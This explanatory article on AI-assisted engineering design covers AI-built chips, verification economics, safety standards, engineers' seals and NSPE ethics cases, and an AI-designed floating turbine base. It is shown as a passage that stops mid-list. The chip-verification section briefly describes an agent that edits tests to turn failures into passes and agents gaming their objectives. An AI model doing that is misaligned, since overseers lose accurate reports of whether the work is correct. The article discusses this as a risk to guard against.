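The speed had other causes besides AI. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design while Broadcom contributed specialist knowledge. Broadcom also turned the design into silicon. It reuses a lot of its logic from one custom chip to the next, which can also shorten a project, according to Tom's Hardware. The team also avoided difficult technologies such as stacking chips on top of each other. Ho would not promise to finish the next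 chip in nine months.

People set the architecture, and OpenAI used AI to explore ways of implementing it, to shorten the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying, and to improve the arithmetic circuits. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that AI-assisted work cut the area of the matrix units by 10% and improved one type of multiplier by 56% over human baselines. Improving a multiplier suits an agent well because a formal tool can check that the new circuit gives the same output as the old one for every input.

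The team went back to the standard tools for sign-off. "There's no real alternative today," Ho said. So the AI-assisted parts of the design had to pass the same final checks as everything else.

The first silicon worked well enough to run several large language models. Shan and colleagues watched benchmark runs in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that the models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, matched those on Nvidia chips. This is useful evidence because the models and the right answers existed independently of the chip. By August, a second version, B0, was already in the factory, with about 25% more performance per watt than the first, A0. Tom's Hardware suspects oversights in A0 but can't tell whether people or AI made them. If B0 goes into production instead of A0, Jalapeño would not count as a first-silicon success in the Siemens survey, even though A0 worked.

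### Redwood, with people at the start

In August 2026, Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, presented Redwood, an AI accelerator for robots and drones. Two human architects wrote the specification. The company says its AI then wrote the RTL, verified it and produced the firmware, all in under two weeks. When the specification changed, a new version was running within 48 hours.

Redwood was running on an FPGA because it has not been taped out. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language article, reports that it produced 12.1 tokens (word fragments) a second at 250 MHz, while Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano produced 28 at 1,020 MHz. Architect Labs projects that a manufactured version would produce 49 a second, with 3.4 times the Jetson's performance per watt. Multiplying 12.1 by the ratio of the two clock speeds gives the same 49, so the speed projection appears to assume that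 the finished chip will reach the Jetson's clock speed and that its memory will keep up. Only layout and manufacture can show whether these assumptions are true.

All of Redwood's blocks reached 95% coverage in verification, and the first version of the RTL that left simulation showed no errors on the FPGA. Coverage shows only that a test reached a line of code or a listed situation, and that test may still expect the wrong answer. Running a real language model is a better check because the AI that designed Redwood did not write that model, but this run tests only the functions the model needs.

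### The same misreading in the circuit and its tests

For example, suppose a specification says: "Cut the power after three over-temperature readings." The customer means three in a row, because the sensor occasionally gives a false reading. An agent takes it to mean three in total since the device was switched on. It writes a counter that goes up by one at each hot reading and never returns to zero, and then writes the tests from the same interpretation:

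| Sensor readings | What the customer wants | What the circuit does | What the agent's test expects | Test result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hot, hot, normal | Keep running | Keeps running | Keep running | Pass |
| Hot, hot, hot | Cut power | Cuts power | Cut power | Pass |
| Hot, normal, hot, normal, hot | Keep running | Cuts power | Cut power | Pass |

The simulator correctly calculated what the circuit does and compared the result with the answer the agent supplied. Coverage can reach 100%, and a formal tool can prove that the circuit always cuts the power at the third hot reading. But if the sensor gives one false hot reading a month, a device that stays on will shut down in its third month for no reason. A short test of the first silicon probably wouldn't reveal the problem either.

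Suppose instead that a second engineer, who has not seen the circuit, writes the tests. If that engineer assumes three in a row, the last test fails. The two engineers then have to ask the customer who is right, because the failure doesn't show that. Chip companies have long separated design from verification partly for this reason. Specifications are often ambiguous in this way. Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success*, based on an earlier edition of the survey, names design errors as the leading cause of functional flaws, and describes changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications as a common complaint.

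Having another agent write the tests helps only if it doesn't tend to misread the specification in the same way as the agent that designed the circuit, and leading models share many of their errors. An agent that can edit both the circuit and the tests can also turn a failure into a pass by changing the test.

Architect Labs addressed part of this problem in a later design, a general-purpose processor called Frostbite. After choosing an architecture, the company's agents switched from English to a formal language to write the specification. That language translates into Lean, a proof checker. The company says this prevents a large class of bugs and makes it harder for agents to game their objectives, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*.

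A formal specification must state whether the three readings have to be consecutive, and a machine can then check the circuit against it. But if the agent gets this wrong in the specification, the machine will prove the wrong circuit correct. Someone who knows what the customer wants still has to read the formal version, or at least work through cases like the one in the last row of the table.

### Another month of checking, or a failed run

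A custom chip takes about two years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to wallstreet-online's *Millionen-Kapital für Nvidia-Schreck*, which draws on Reuters. This example assumes a development cost of $240 million, or $10 million a month, plus $20 million for new masks and four months to find the fault, correct it and get new chips if the first run fails. A failed run would then cost $60 million ($20 million plus four months at $10 million).

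An extra month of verification costs $10 million and a failed run costs $60 million, so the extra month pays for itself if it lowers the chance of failure by at least 17 percentage points (10/60), which is a large reduction for one month of work. If each month of delay also loses the company $40 million in profit, the extra month costs $50 million and a failed run costs $220 million, so the reduction has to be at least 23 points. A company that loses profit from delay therefore has a weaker reason to keep checking, even though a failed run would cost it more.

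AI could make checking cheaper. If agents do a month's worth of checking in a week, the checking in the first example costs about $2.5 million and pays for itself if it lowers the risk by only 4 points. New masks and the wait for the factory cost as much as before. Quilter's circuit boards were different because a fast layout tool also made a replacement board arrive sooner. Chip companies that use agents well should therefore check more, provided the extra checks can find new faults. More tests based on a misinterpretation of "three readings" would not lower the risk.

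The low success rate may have the opposite effect. If a team expects to need a second run whatever it does, another month of work before the first looks like a waste, and the manager may prefer to tape out early and look for faults on real silicon, where tests run a million times faster. That can be sensible, but the price of the first run then does little to encourage care, and the team relies on finding the remaining faults before the second. The Siemens survey does not show how many companies plan this way.

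The calculation also leaves out faults that cost the company little. A security hole that nobody finds for three years doesn't delay production, and a customer may bear the losses from it.

### What cars and aircraft add

Chips in cars and aircraft face further requirements. Carmakers generally expect suppliers of safety-related electronics to follow ISO 26262, an international standard that grades safety requirements from A to D by how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could still control the car. At level D, safety assessors must be independent of the department that made the product. Aircraft regulators accept DO-254, which grades hardware from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The developer has to trace each requirement through the design to a test result, and at levels A and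 B the verification must be independent of the designer.

Both standards also cover the design tools. Under ISO 26262, the user assesses whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely another step is to prevent or catch the error. If that is very likely, the tool needs no qualification. Otherwise the user needs evidence that the tool can be trusted, such as test results, a review of how its maker developed it or a record of earlier use. Similarly, DO-254 requires no qualification for a tool if someone independently checks its output.

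An AI agent would be hard to qualify directly. Testing a tool is informative if the tool behaves the same way next time, but a language model can give different answers to the same request, and its maker may replace it within months. Ho said that OpenAI's models improved enormously during the Jalapeño project. Such improvement is good for productivity, but it makes old test results a poor guide to the current model.

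The practical route is to leave the agent unqualified and check everything it produces. An agent could then write the RTL for a brake controller if people wrote the tests and trusted tools ran them. If the agent also wrote the tests, the check would no longer be independent, and there would no longer be a good reason to skip qualification. Neither standard was written with language models in mind, but the existing rules seem to work quite well on this point.

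### When a mistake costs less

Engineers can correct the circuit in an FPGA by loading another file, so they don't need new masks. According to Siemens EDA's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), many FPGA teams therefore do little verification before trying the circuit in the lab, which is reasonable for simple designs but increasingly impractical for large ones. SemiWiki reports that in an earlier edition of the survey, only 17% of FPGA projects released a product without a significant bug. The 2026 edition found that more bugs were escaping into production. These findings fit the idea that people check less when mistakes are cheap to fix, although FPGA teams also differ from other chip teams in experience and budget.

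Customers can also lower the price by putting their designs on one set of masks and splitting the bill, with each receiving a small number of chips. Through Tiny Tapeout, a project aimed mainly at students and hobbyists, a small design can cost a few hundred dollars. The factory still takes months, so a company with a product to launch keeps most of its reason to be careful. In the example above, the delay accounts for $40 million of the $60 million, so sharing the masks would save at most $20 million. A hobbyist with no launch date loses very little if the chip fails, but hardly anyone else depends on it.

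Aircraft makers also use FPGAs, and DO-254 applies to the circuits loaded into these chips. Loading a corrected file may take minutes, but the developer still has to work out what the change affects, repeat the relevant tests and update the evidence before the aircraft can fly with the corrected circuit.

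## The professional engineer's seal on an AI-drafted design

Structural drawings for a bridge or a hotel usually need a licensed engineer's seal before they can go to the building authority, while a circuit board or a chip can go on sale without any engineer's signature. Bridges and buildings need the seal more because they rarely get a serious physical test. Each one is more or less a prototype, but nobody loads it until it breaks, and people start using it as soon as it's finished. Most of the protection has to come from checks on paper and from the engineer who vouches for them.

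### What a seal certifies

In the US, each state licenses its own engineers. The usual route is an accredited degree, an exam on engineering fundamentals, about four years of experience and a second exam in a particular field. Licensed engineers have a seal, once a rubber stamp and now often an electronic file, that shows their name and licence number. Most engineers who work on their employer's own products don't need a licence, because of a rule called the industrial exemption.

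According to NSPE, an engineer who signs and seals a document vouches that they prepared the work or directly controlled or supervised it, that they believe it meets the profession's usual standards, and that they consider it ready for the building authority to review. Engineers call the control or supervision "responsible charge", and most of the trouble with AI-drafted designs comes from vouching for it.

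### What the signer can lose

The most obvious risk to the engineer is losing their licence, although boards seldom take it away. *Engineering Ethics in Texas*, an article by PDH-Pro, a company that sells courses to engineers, counts the Texas board's disciplinary decisions from 2024 and 2025. Misuse of the seal was the most common violation, accounting for 8 of the 31 cases. Nearly all the cases ended in a fine of between $500 and $5,000. Four led to a suspension and two to a revocation.

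California's Board for Professional Engineers, Land Surveyors, and Geologists (2026) completed 449 investigations in the year to June 2026. It referred 163 of them for a citation, which is an informal penalty, and 17 for formal discipline. Final disciplinary decisions took an average of 841 days from the opening of the case. These figures cover three professions and every kind of complaint, so they don't show how the board treats bad designs.

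Boards also depend on somebody complaining. In North Carolina, 47% of the engineering cases came from the public, 21% from other engineers and 5% from building inspectors, according to *Rules of Professional Conduct* (Evans, 2026), a presentation by an official of the state's licensing board. The board had about 34,000 licensed engineers and about 48 engineering cases in the 2025 financial year, or about one case for every 700 engineers. A beam that is too weak but hasn't failed yet is unlikely to lead to a complaint, so a careless signer can go unpunished for decades.

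A negligence claim can cost far more than a fine. The person suing has to show that the engineer owed them reasonable care, fell short of it and caused a loss. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, courts generally require the care and competence that peers of good standing ordinarily exercise, not perfection, unless a law or a contract sets a higher standard.

Kassabian and Lim (2024), an engineer and a lawyer who advise design firms, point out that the signer's firm stays responsible for errors in the sealed documents when AI is used, while software suppliers disclaim liability for the output in their terms of use. NSPE wants people who build or deploy AI that directly affects public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. For now that is only the society's position, and the signer may be the only person involved who could lose a licence over an error.

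Engineers are rarely prosecuted and even more rarely convicted. Prosecutors charged Robert Wood, a former engineer, with criminal negligence after the roof of a shopping centre in Elliot Lake, Ontario, collapsed in 2012 and killed two people. Wood had inspected the building a few weeks earlier and reported that it was structurally sound. A judge acquitted him in 2017.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

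On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the atrium of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell onto a crowded dance. The collapse killed 114 people and injured more than 200. An engineer had sealed the structural drawings, but nobody had calculated whether the connection that failed was strong enough.

The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling, through the beams of the upper walkway and down to the lower one, with a nut under each beam to hold it up. The steel fabricator proposed replacing each long rod with two shorter ones, which would be easier to make and install. One rod would run from the ceiling to the upper walkway, and the other would hang the lower walkway from the upper walkway's beams.

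Suppose each walkway puts 1 tonne on each rod. With a single long rod, the nut under the upper beam holds up 1 tonne, because the lower walkway hangs from the rod itself. With two rods, the same nut has to hold up both walkways, or 2 tonnes. Similarly, if two people are hanging from a rope and the lower one lets go and grabs the upper one's legs, the upper one's grip has to hold them both. The top of the rod carries 2 tonnes in both designs, so a reviewer who checked only the rods would have found no difference.

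The engineering firm received 42 of the fabricator's drawings, including the ones with the new rods, and returned them with its review stamp ten days later. The engineers expected the fabricator to design the connection, but the fabricator believed the engineers already had. After part of the atrium roof fell in during construction, the firm rechecked the atrium's design and reported no problem with the walkways. The National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory that investigated the walkway collapse, found that the finished connection could carry only about 30% of the load the building code required. Even the original design would have carried only about 60%.

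Missouri revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer. Their firm lost its right to practise in the state. Nobody was convicted of a crime. Victims and their families received at least $140 million in civil cases, much of it from the hotel's owner.

Engineers already faced the threat of these penalties before the collapse, but nobody did a short calculation. Engineers who believe somebody else has checked a detail don't feel they are taking a risk. AI could easily create the same misunderstanding. If a tool draws a neat connection with bolts and dimensions, a busy signer may assume it also calculated the connection's strength.

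### One engineer, two reviews

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review considered AI drafting in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The board's opinions don't bind courts or licensing boards, but they are the profession's most detailed reasoning on the subject so far.

"Engineer A", an experienced environmental engineer, had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and prepare plans for changes to the groundwater equipment at the same site. A mentor who used to review Engineer A's reports had just retired, so Engineer A used one AI tool to draft the report and another to draft the plans. The second tool was new to the market and unfamiliar to Engineer A.

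Engineer A reviewed the report thoroughly, checking the key facts against journal articles, searching for copied phrases and rewording some passages. Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review and made a few adjustments to suit the site. The client thought the report read as if two people had written it but was otherwise satisfied with it. The client also found that the plans had dimensions that didn't line up and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

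Engineer A was technically strong but unsure about writing, which may explain why they reviewed the text carefully but not the plans. People probably check hardest where they trust themselves least. That would be a bad habit with AI-drafted designs, because faults can do the most harm in the signer's own specialty.

The Board of Ethical Review made three rulings:

1. Using AI for the report was partly ethical and partly unethical. The review was good enough, but Engineer A had put the client's private information into an open AI tool without permission and had left out technical citations.
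2. Using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself. Sealing them without keeping responsible charge over the tool and its output was.
3. Engineer A had no professional or ethical duty to tell the client about the AI, unless the contract required it.

The third ruling fits badly with the board's discussion. In the discussion, the board argued that AI had "fundamentally shaped" both documents and that this warranted disclosure under the rule that requires engineers to credit other people's work. In its conclusion, however, the board treated AI like any other design software and only encouraged engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a large part.

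There's a reasonable case for the weaker rule. Kassabian and Lim note that engineers already use spelling checkers and analysis software without announcing it, and that it's hard to record exactly where AI contributed to their work. But in this case the client's check was the one that worked, and a client who doesn't know that an unfamiliar tool drew the plans has less reason to look harder or pay for a second review.

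### Could anyone seal a design made entirely by AI?

NSPE's *Responsible Charge* says the engineer must be actively engaged "from conception to completion" and must personally make the engineering decisions or direct the people who make them. Reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them, without involvement in the design, doesn't count as responsible charge.

Suppose a property developer has an AI system produce a full set of structural drawings for a small warehouse, then asks an engineer to seal them. The closest precedent is Case 16-2, in which a contractor designed a fire sprinkler system without an engineer and then asked one to review and seal it. According to NSPE, the engineer should decline, despite having plenty of experience with sprinklers. The engineer should instead restart the design by evaluating the hazards and choosing the protection, then let the contractor's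 technicians do the detailed layout. By the same reasoning, no engineer could seal the warehouse drawings as delivered, even if they were good.

In another NSPE case, a public agency decided how to repair its underground pipes and hired a firm to draw the plans. The firm's engineer was qualified, supervised the drafting and reviewed the drawings, but never received the data on the condition of the pipes. NSPE ruled that it would be unethical for the engineer to seal the drawings and warned against "plan-stamping". So even an engineer who redraws an AI system's design can't seal it if the system made all the decisions.

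Suppose the developer goes to the engineer first. The engineer works out the loads, chooses a steel frame and gives these constraints to the AI system, which proposes a layout. The engineer rejects one column, asks for thicker beams, approves the connections and checks the final drawings in detail. NSPE would probably accept this seal. In Case 24-2, the board compared AI to an intern whose supervisor sets guidelines, challenges suggestions and accepts the result only after understanding it.

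The difficult cases lie between these two. An engineer might write a one-page brief, leave an agent running overnight and find 60 finished drawings in the morning. The engineer took part at the beginning and the end, but the agent made hundreds of decisions in between with no one watching. A firm could fix this by making the agent stop for approval after the loads, the layout and the connections. But each stop slows the work, and the firm usually bought the agent to save time.

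It's also unclear how long the strict reading will last, because NSPE has relaxed it before. In Case 86-2, the board found it unethical for a chief engineer to seal plans from a large office that produced too many designs for one person to check in detail. Engineers objected that many of them worked that way, and in Case 90-6 the board decided that a review "in some detail" was enough if the engineer also directed and controlled the work. NSPE explained that its code has to follow prevailing practice and must not require the impossible. If most firms let AI agents run overnight in 2030, the board may hear the same objection again.

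### What licensing boards now ask for

State boards have started to write their own guidance. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) approved guidelines in July 2025 that require an engineer who uses AI to control all input data, oversee both the work in progress and the final product, and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. Engineers must also keep records that demonstrate this, and according to Evans's presentation, they bear the burden of showing responsible charge.

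The reproduction test works well for ordinary work. An engineer who could have designed a beam by hand can tell when the AI's beam looks wrong, and the test stops people from using AI to practise outside their field. It works badly for some other uses, such as when a program tries 10,000 arrangements of a roof truss and picks the lightest. No engineer could repeat that search by hand, although checking that the chosen truss is strong enough is routine. The rule would forbid this fairly safe use of AI if "reproducing the output" meant finding the same truss, so it seems more sensible to read it as only confirming by other methods that the truss works.

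Shortly before, in May 2024, North Carolina's board had also dropped a rule that engineers could have responsible charge only over their own employees, according to Eben in *Law*, a column for a construction newspaper. The change made it easier to seal work from outside the firm, so the detailed conditions on supervision now matter more.

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), to which the state boards belong, adopted a position statement on AI in 2025. In it, NCEES asks engineers to check AI outputs independently and to document methods, data and assumptions, and urges each board to write specific rules. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed the statement on to Idaho's engineers in January in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), noting that it was not part of Idaho's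 law or rules. Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, wrote in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that investigators should expect inconsistent guidance for some time. Cornett would limit AI to administrative work at first, so that firms gain experience before using it on anything they seal.

As in the US, each Canadian province or territory regulates its own engineers, but several Canadian regulators have been more specific about AI than their US counterparts. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), which Ontario's regulator has also adopted as guidance, builds on British Columbia's existing quality rules. Engineers must document their checks and keep project records for at least ten years. If a risk assessment shows that the work is high-risk, a separate professional must review it. Under the advisory, engineers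 should also not rely on AI for projects with safety risks unless they understand the reasoning behind its output, which, read literally, would rule out most uses of a large language model on a bridge project.

PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, asks for more human review because engineers often can't inspect how a language model works. Engineers should test the tool on problems with known answers, find out where it fails and verify its output independently. They must also tell clients when AI materially influences a deliverable, and they can't blame the software in a disciplinary hearing. By contrast, APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), from Alberta's regulator, treats AI results much like those from a calculator or a lookup table.

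| Place | Date | Main demand on the engineer | Duty to disclose AI use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British Columbia | November 2024 | Documented checks, and a second professional for high-risk work | No explicit duty |
| Alberta | July 2025 | Confirm results as with other software | General advice to inform clients about emerging technologies |
| North Carolina | July 2025 | Oversee work in progress and be able to reproduce the output without AI | Not mentioned |
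| Newfoundland and Labrador | May 2026 | Independent verification, with a record of the tool, its version and the checks | Yes, if AI materially influences a deliverable |

British Columbia's requirement for a second professional is probably the most useful of these. The others rely on the signer to work carefully under pressure, whereas a separate reviewer can catch a fault the signer misses. An engineer who had no part in the Hyatt Regency project might have rejected its connection if told to calculate it from scratch.

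None of this guidance stops an unlicensed person from copying a seal. Evans reports a national rise in fraud by people who sell engineering work on freelance websites under real engineers' licence numbers. AI has already helped to produce fraudulent documents, and it also makes drawings look professional, which removes one of the clues that used to expose a fake. Evans asks whether engineers will eventually have to use only electronic seals that a recipient can authenticate.

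### How often people miss a machine's mistakes

Most of this guidance assumes that a qualified reviewer will find the faults in AI output, but there is very little direct evidence for this. No published experiment appears to have given licensed engineers AI-drafted plans with planted faults and counted how many faults they found. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of work, and most of it measures how often people follow bad advice.

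*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* reports a 2024 experiment in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells on 20 slides, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Their overall accuracy improved with the AI, but in 7% of the AI-assisted assessments, they changed a correct first answer to a wrong one after bad advice. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. Unlike the pathologists, an engineer who opens a finished AI drawing has no earlier answer to compare it with, and so may be easier to mislead.

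Training or a sense of duty may make people less likely to follow incorrect advice from a decision aid. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0% (143 instances), and the cadets at a rate of 3.9% (20 instances). Cadets differ from the public in age, education and much else, so the experiment can't show that professional responsibility caused the difference.

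*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of earlier studies, is more encouraging for engineers. It found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had a reason to finish quickly. Where experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. Engineers who could lose their licence do have one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect the strength of the bias.

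Still, these experiments didn't test for omissions, the kind of fault that mattered most in Case 24-2. The safety features were missing, so there was nothing on the page to look wrong. Research on older automated systems in aviation and monitoring has found that people overlook problems that the system fails to flag, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI drafts also seem prone to leaving things out. *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making* (2026), a case study of the wiring for a heat pump, warns that AI recommendations in work governed by safety codes can sound plausible but often rest on incomplete assumptions. A reviewer looking for omissions needs a list of what the design should include, and that list should not come from the AI system that made the drawing.

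### Three times the drawings, the same signers

Even a good reviewer needs time to check a drawing. Suppose a hypothetical firm has two signers who each spend 20 hours a week reviewing drawings. If the firm produces 40 drawings a week, each drawing gets an hour of review. If AI triples the output to 120 and the firm hires no more signers, each drawing gets 20 minutes.

Suppose that AI triples a firm's output from 40 drawings a week to 120, and that the time signers have for each drawing falls from an hour to 20 minutes. Suppose also that 1 drawing in 20 has a serious fault, and that signers find 80% of these faults in an hour but only 50% in 20 minutes. Before AI, they would miss an average of 0.4 of the 2 faulty drawings they receive each week. With AI, they would miss an average of 3 out of 6, so the firm would release 7.5 times as many faulty drawings. To keep each drawing as safe as before,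 the AI would have to lower the fault rate to 1 in 50.

This calculation is too favorable to the firm, because responsible charge also requires the signers to take part in the design. Suppose each project has 20 drawings and needs five hours of a signer's decisions, taken from the same 40 hours. Before AI, the firm's two projects a week need 10 hours of decisions, which leaves 45 minutes to review each drawing. With six projects, decisions take 30 hours and leave only 5 minutes per drawing. Seeing this, a manager will be tempted to cut the five hours of decisions per project. The signers would then be reviewing finished work, which NSPE doesn't accept as responsible charge.

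The result can be much better in a small practice, where the signer also does the drafting. An engineer who spends 30 hours drafting ten drawings and 10 hours checking them has an hour to check each one. If AI cuts the drafting to 10 hours and triples the output, the engineer has 30 hours to check 30 drawings, still an hour each. The outcome depends on who gets the hours AI saves. Clients may claim them, and Kassabian and Lim expect clients who pay for time to insist on every time-saving tool.

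Software could also take over part of the review. Kassabian and Lim note that human checkers get tired and distracted, and suggest that AI could do very large volumes of rule-based checking better and point people to the places that need attention. If checking dimensions and code clauses took 40 minutes of the original hour, and software did it equally well, the signer could spend the remaining 20 minutes on the same questions of judgement as before.

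Automated checks may not work as well as an engineer's. In software testing, automatically generated tests are often more efficient than manual ones but find fewer naturally occurring faults than tests designed by experienced engineers, according to *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (2026). An AI checker could also make the same errors as the AI that drew the plans. A conventional program with fixed rules seems safer for checking dimensions.

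### Whether courts will expect more or less

A court hearing a negligence claim will normally ask what a competent engineer would have done, and AI could change the answer in either direction.

The Mondaq commentary argues that AI will raise the standard. Once the profession accepts that a tool improves safety, failing to use it will look negligent, just as refusing to use computer-aided design would today. Kassabian and Lim raise a similar possibility by analogy with self-driving cars, suggesting that people ought to use a technology once it is clearly better than most humans, even if it isn't perfect. A precedent outside engineering dates from 1932, when a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios, which would have warned the crews of a storm, even though most tugs had none. On this view, a lawyer could soon ask an engineer why nobody ran a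 cheap AI check that would have found the missing handrail.

This argument depends on AI tools becoming reliable and widely accepted. Prevatt (2026), in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, objects that discussions of AI in the profession too often present its adoption as inevitable. If the tools keep leaving out safety features, an engineer who avoids them will have a good defence.

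The opposite view follows from the legal test, in which the court compares an engineer with peers, usually through other engineers' testimony. If most of those peers come to spend 20 minutes on an AI-drafted plan, an expert witness can truthfully testify that 20 minutes is normal. NSPE's retreat between Case 86-2 and Case 90-6 shows how the standard can fall without anyone deciding to lower it.

Written guidance makes such a slide harder. The Board of Ethical Review stated in Case 24-2 that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work, and a claimant's lawyer could quote that to a jury. PEGNL warns that ignoring its guidelines could lead to discipline. Both changes could also happen together, with courts coming to expect more automated checks while accepting that the signer personally understands less of the design. That would probably improve the checking of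 dimensions and code clauses, but it could weaken the checking of a connection like the one at the Hyatt Regency, where someone had to notice that a small change in the rods altered the load path.

There may also be fewer people who can notice such things. *Engineering judgement in the age of AI*, an article from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, argues that an engineer who has never checked a retaining wall by hand will struggle to spot a subtle error in an AI-generated one. This is an opinion, not a measurement, but it points to a weakness in North Carolina's rule. Today's senior engineers can reproduce an AI's output because they spent years doing such work. Junior engineers who start with AI will need some of that practice too, so their employers will have to pay for hours of work that a machine could have done in minutes.

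## A floating wind turbine base designed by AI and approved in principle

Classification societies usually provide the outside check on offshore structures. These organisations write technical rules and check designs, shipyards and finished vessels against them. The AI Engineer, an AI system from a team at Zhejiang University in China, designed a floating base for a 20-megawatt wind turbine. The China Classification Society gave the design "approval in principle", an early stage of the check that covers a concept on paper.

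In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Tianyi Yu and colleagues also argue that their system's scoring module, the Automated Reviewer, faithfully predicts how a professional regulator would judge a design. If it does, a company could screen thousands of designs and trust the scores. The approval is good evidence that AI can help produce a workable concept, but the evidence for the bolder claim about the Automated Reviewer is weak.

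### From a plain-language brief to drawings

A floating turbine stands on a hull that mooring lines hold in place. The hull has to keep the tower nearly upright and survive storms, and keeping it cheap makes both harder. In The AI Engineer, a language model selects the next engineering program to run and its settings, and the programs do the calculations.

The language model first turns the brief into a structured specification, which combines the owner's wishes, the sea conditions at the site and the classification society's rules.

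The system next designs the shape, starting from OC4, a published reference design for a floating base. It marks out the space that the structure may occupy, and an optimisation program divides this space into small blocks and calculates how much each contributes to the stiffness. The program removes blocks that contribute little and puts material back where stress is high, while bringing the total volume towards a set fraction of the original. It stops when another round changes the stiffness by less than 0.1%. The system then enlarges the layout to suit the turbine. It keeps the depth the same and multiplies the widths by roughly the square root of the increase in power, so a layout for a 5-megawatt turbine would become about twice as wide for a 20-megawatt one.

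The system sizes the parts with particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of trial designs with different tube diameters and wall thicknesses moves step by step towards the best ones found so far. It looks for the design that uses the least steel while meeting several limits. During operation, the base may tilt by at most 5° on average and 10° at its peak, and stresses must stay within what the rules allow. The structure's natural frequency must also stay clear of the frequencies of the rotor and its blades, because small pushes at a matching frequency build up into large swings. The welds need a calculated fatigue life of 75 years, three times the planned 25 years of service. The swarm uses quick calculations, and a simulator called Zwind then models the wind, waves, moorings and turbine controls together, in normal operation and in extreme storms.

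If a program crashes or a design breaks a limit, the system picks a repair from a fixed list, such as a new mesh, smaller load steps, different dimensions or a return to the shape stage.

Finally, the system produces drawings and a report, and the Automated Reviewer scores the design out of 100. The search stops when a design meets every physical limit and scores at least 85, with none of its five sub-scores below 60. The design submitted to the society scored 91.

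### Eight per cent less steel

The AI-generated base needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt. TuQiang, a base for the same size of turbine that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years, needs 278. For a 20-megawatt turbine, the AI-generated base therefore needs about 5,110 tonnes instead of 5,560, or 8.1% less. In simulations of extreme seas, it moved about as much as TuQiang or less.

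Two of the paper's authors also worked on TuQiang, however. Lizhong Wang is its chief scientist, and Yan Li is the chief engineer of its foundation and supplied its design information. The AI system therefore had the benefit of a finished human design for the same kind of turbine, so the two years of work by 200 people are a poor measure of the effort the system could replace.

The materials also differ. TuQiang is a hybrid of steel and concrete, and its designers increased the share of concrete partly to save steel, according to Seetao's *The world's largest single floating wind turbine empirical project has been launched* (2026). The AI system's sizing formula counts only steel. Comparing steel per megawatt leaves out TuQiang's concrete, so it doesn't show which base uses less material overall or costs less to build.

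Yu and colleagues also report a cost of 18,197 yuan per kilowatt, which is 8.1% below TuQiang's 19,800, the same percentage as the steel saving. Multiplying TuQiang's cost by the ratio of the two steel figures gives 18,197, so the team probably calculated the cost from the steel. If so, the lower cost adds no evidence beyond the steel saving.

### What approval in principle covers

Classification began in the 1760s, when marine insurers who met at Lloyd's coffee house in London wanted an independent opinion of the ships they were asked to insure. Members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) now class more than 90% of the commercial tonnage in international trade, according to the association's paper *Classification societies* (2022).

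For a new ship, the society reviews the plans, sends surveyors to the shipyard and to the factories that make key components, and attends the sea trials before it issues a certificate. It then surveys the ship every year, with a much more thorough survey every fifth year. IACS warns that the certificate confirms only that the ship complies with the society's rules and is not a warranty of safety. The system also depends on builders and owners disclosing damage and other problems.

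Approval in principle comes near the start of this process, at an early concept stage. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) grants it partly to help clients show project partners and regulators that an idea is feasible. According to ABS's *Approval in Principle and Novel Concept Classification* (2017), the approval confirms that a concept complies with the intent of the most applicable rules, subject to a list of conditions. The client also receives a road map of the work and documents that final approval will require. Such approvals are fairly common. Bureau Veritas, another society, reviews more than 80 a year, and the Norwegian society DNV (2025) announced three for a single Chinese shipbuilder on one day.

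The Zhejiang team submitted drawings and calculations covering the hull's strength, its stability when intact and when damaged, its motion in waves, and its moorings. The society's experts asked three rounds of questions, first about the design rationale and basic stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme conditions. The team answered with extra analyses and revisions to the design, and then received the certificate.

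A lot of work remains before anyone could build this base:

- People have to do the detailed design, including weld maps, a schedule for inspecting the welds, and plans for lifting the sections in the yard. The AI system produces none of these.
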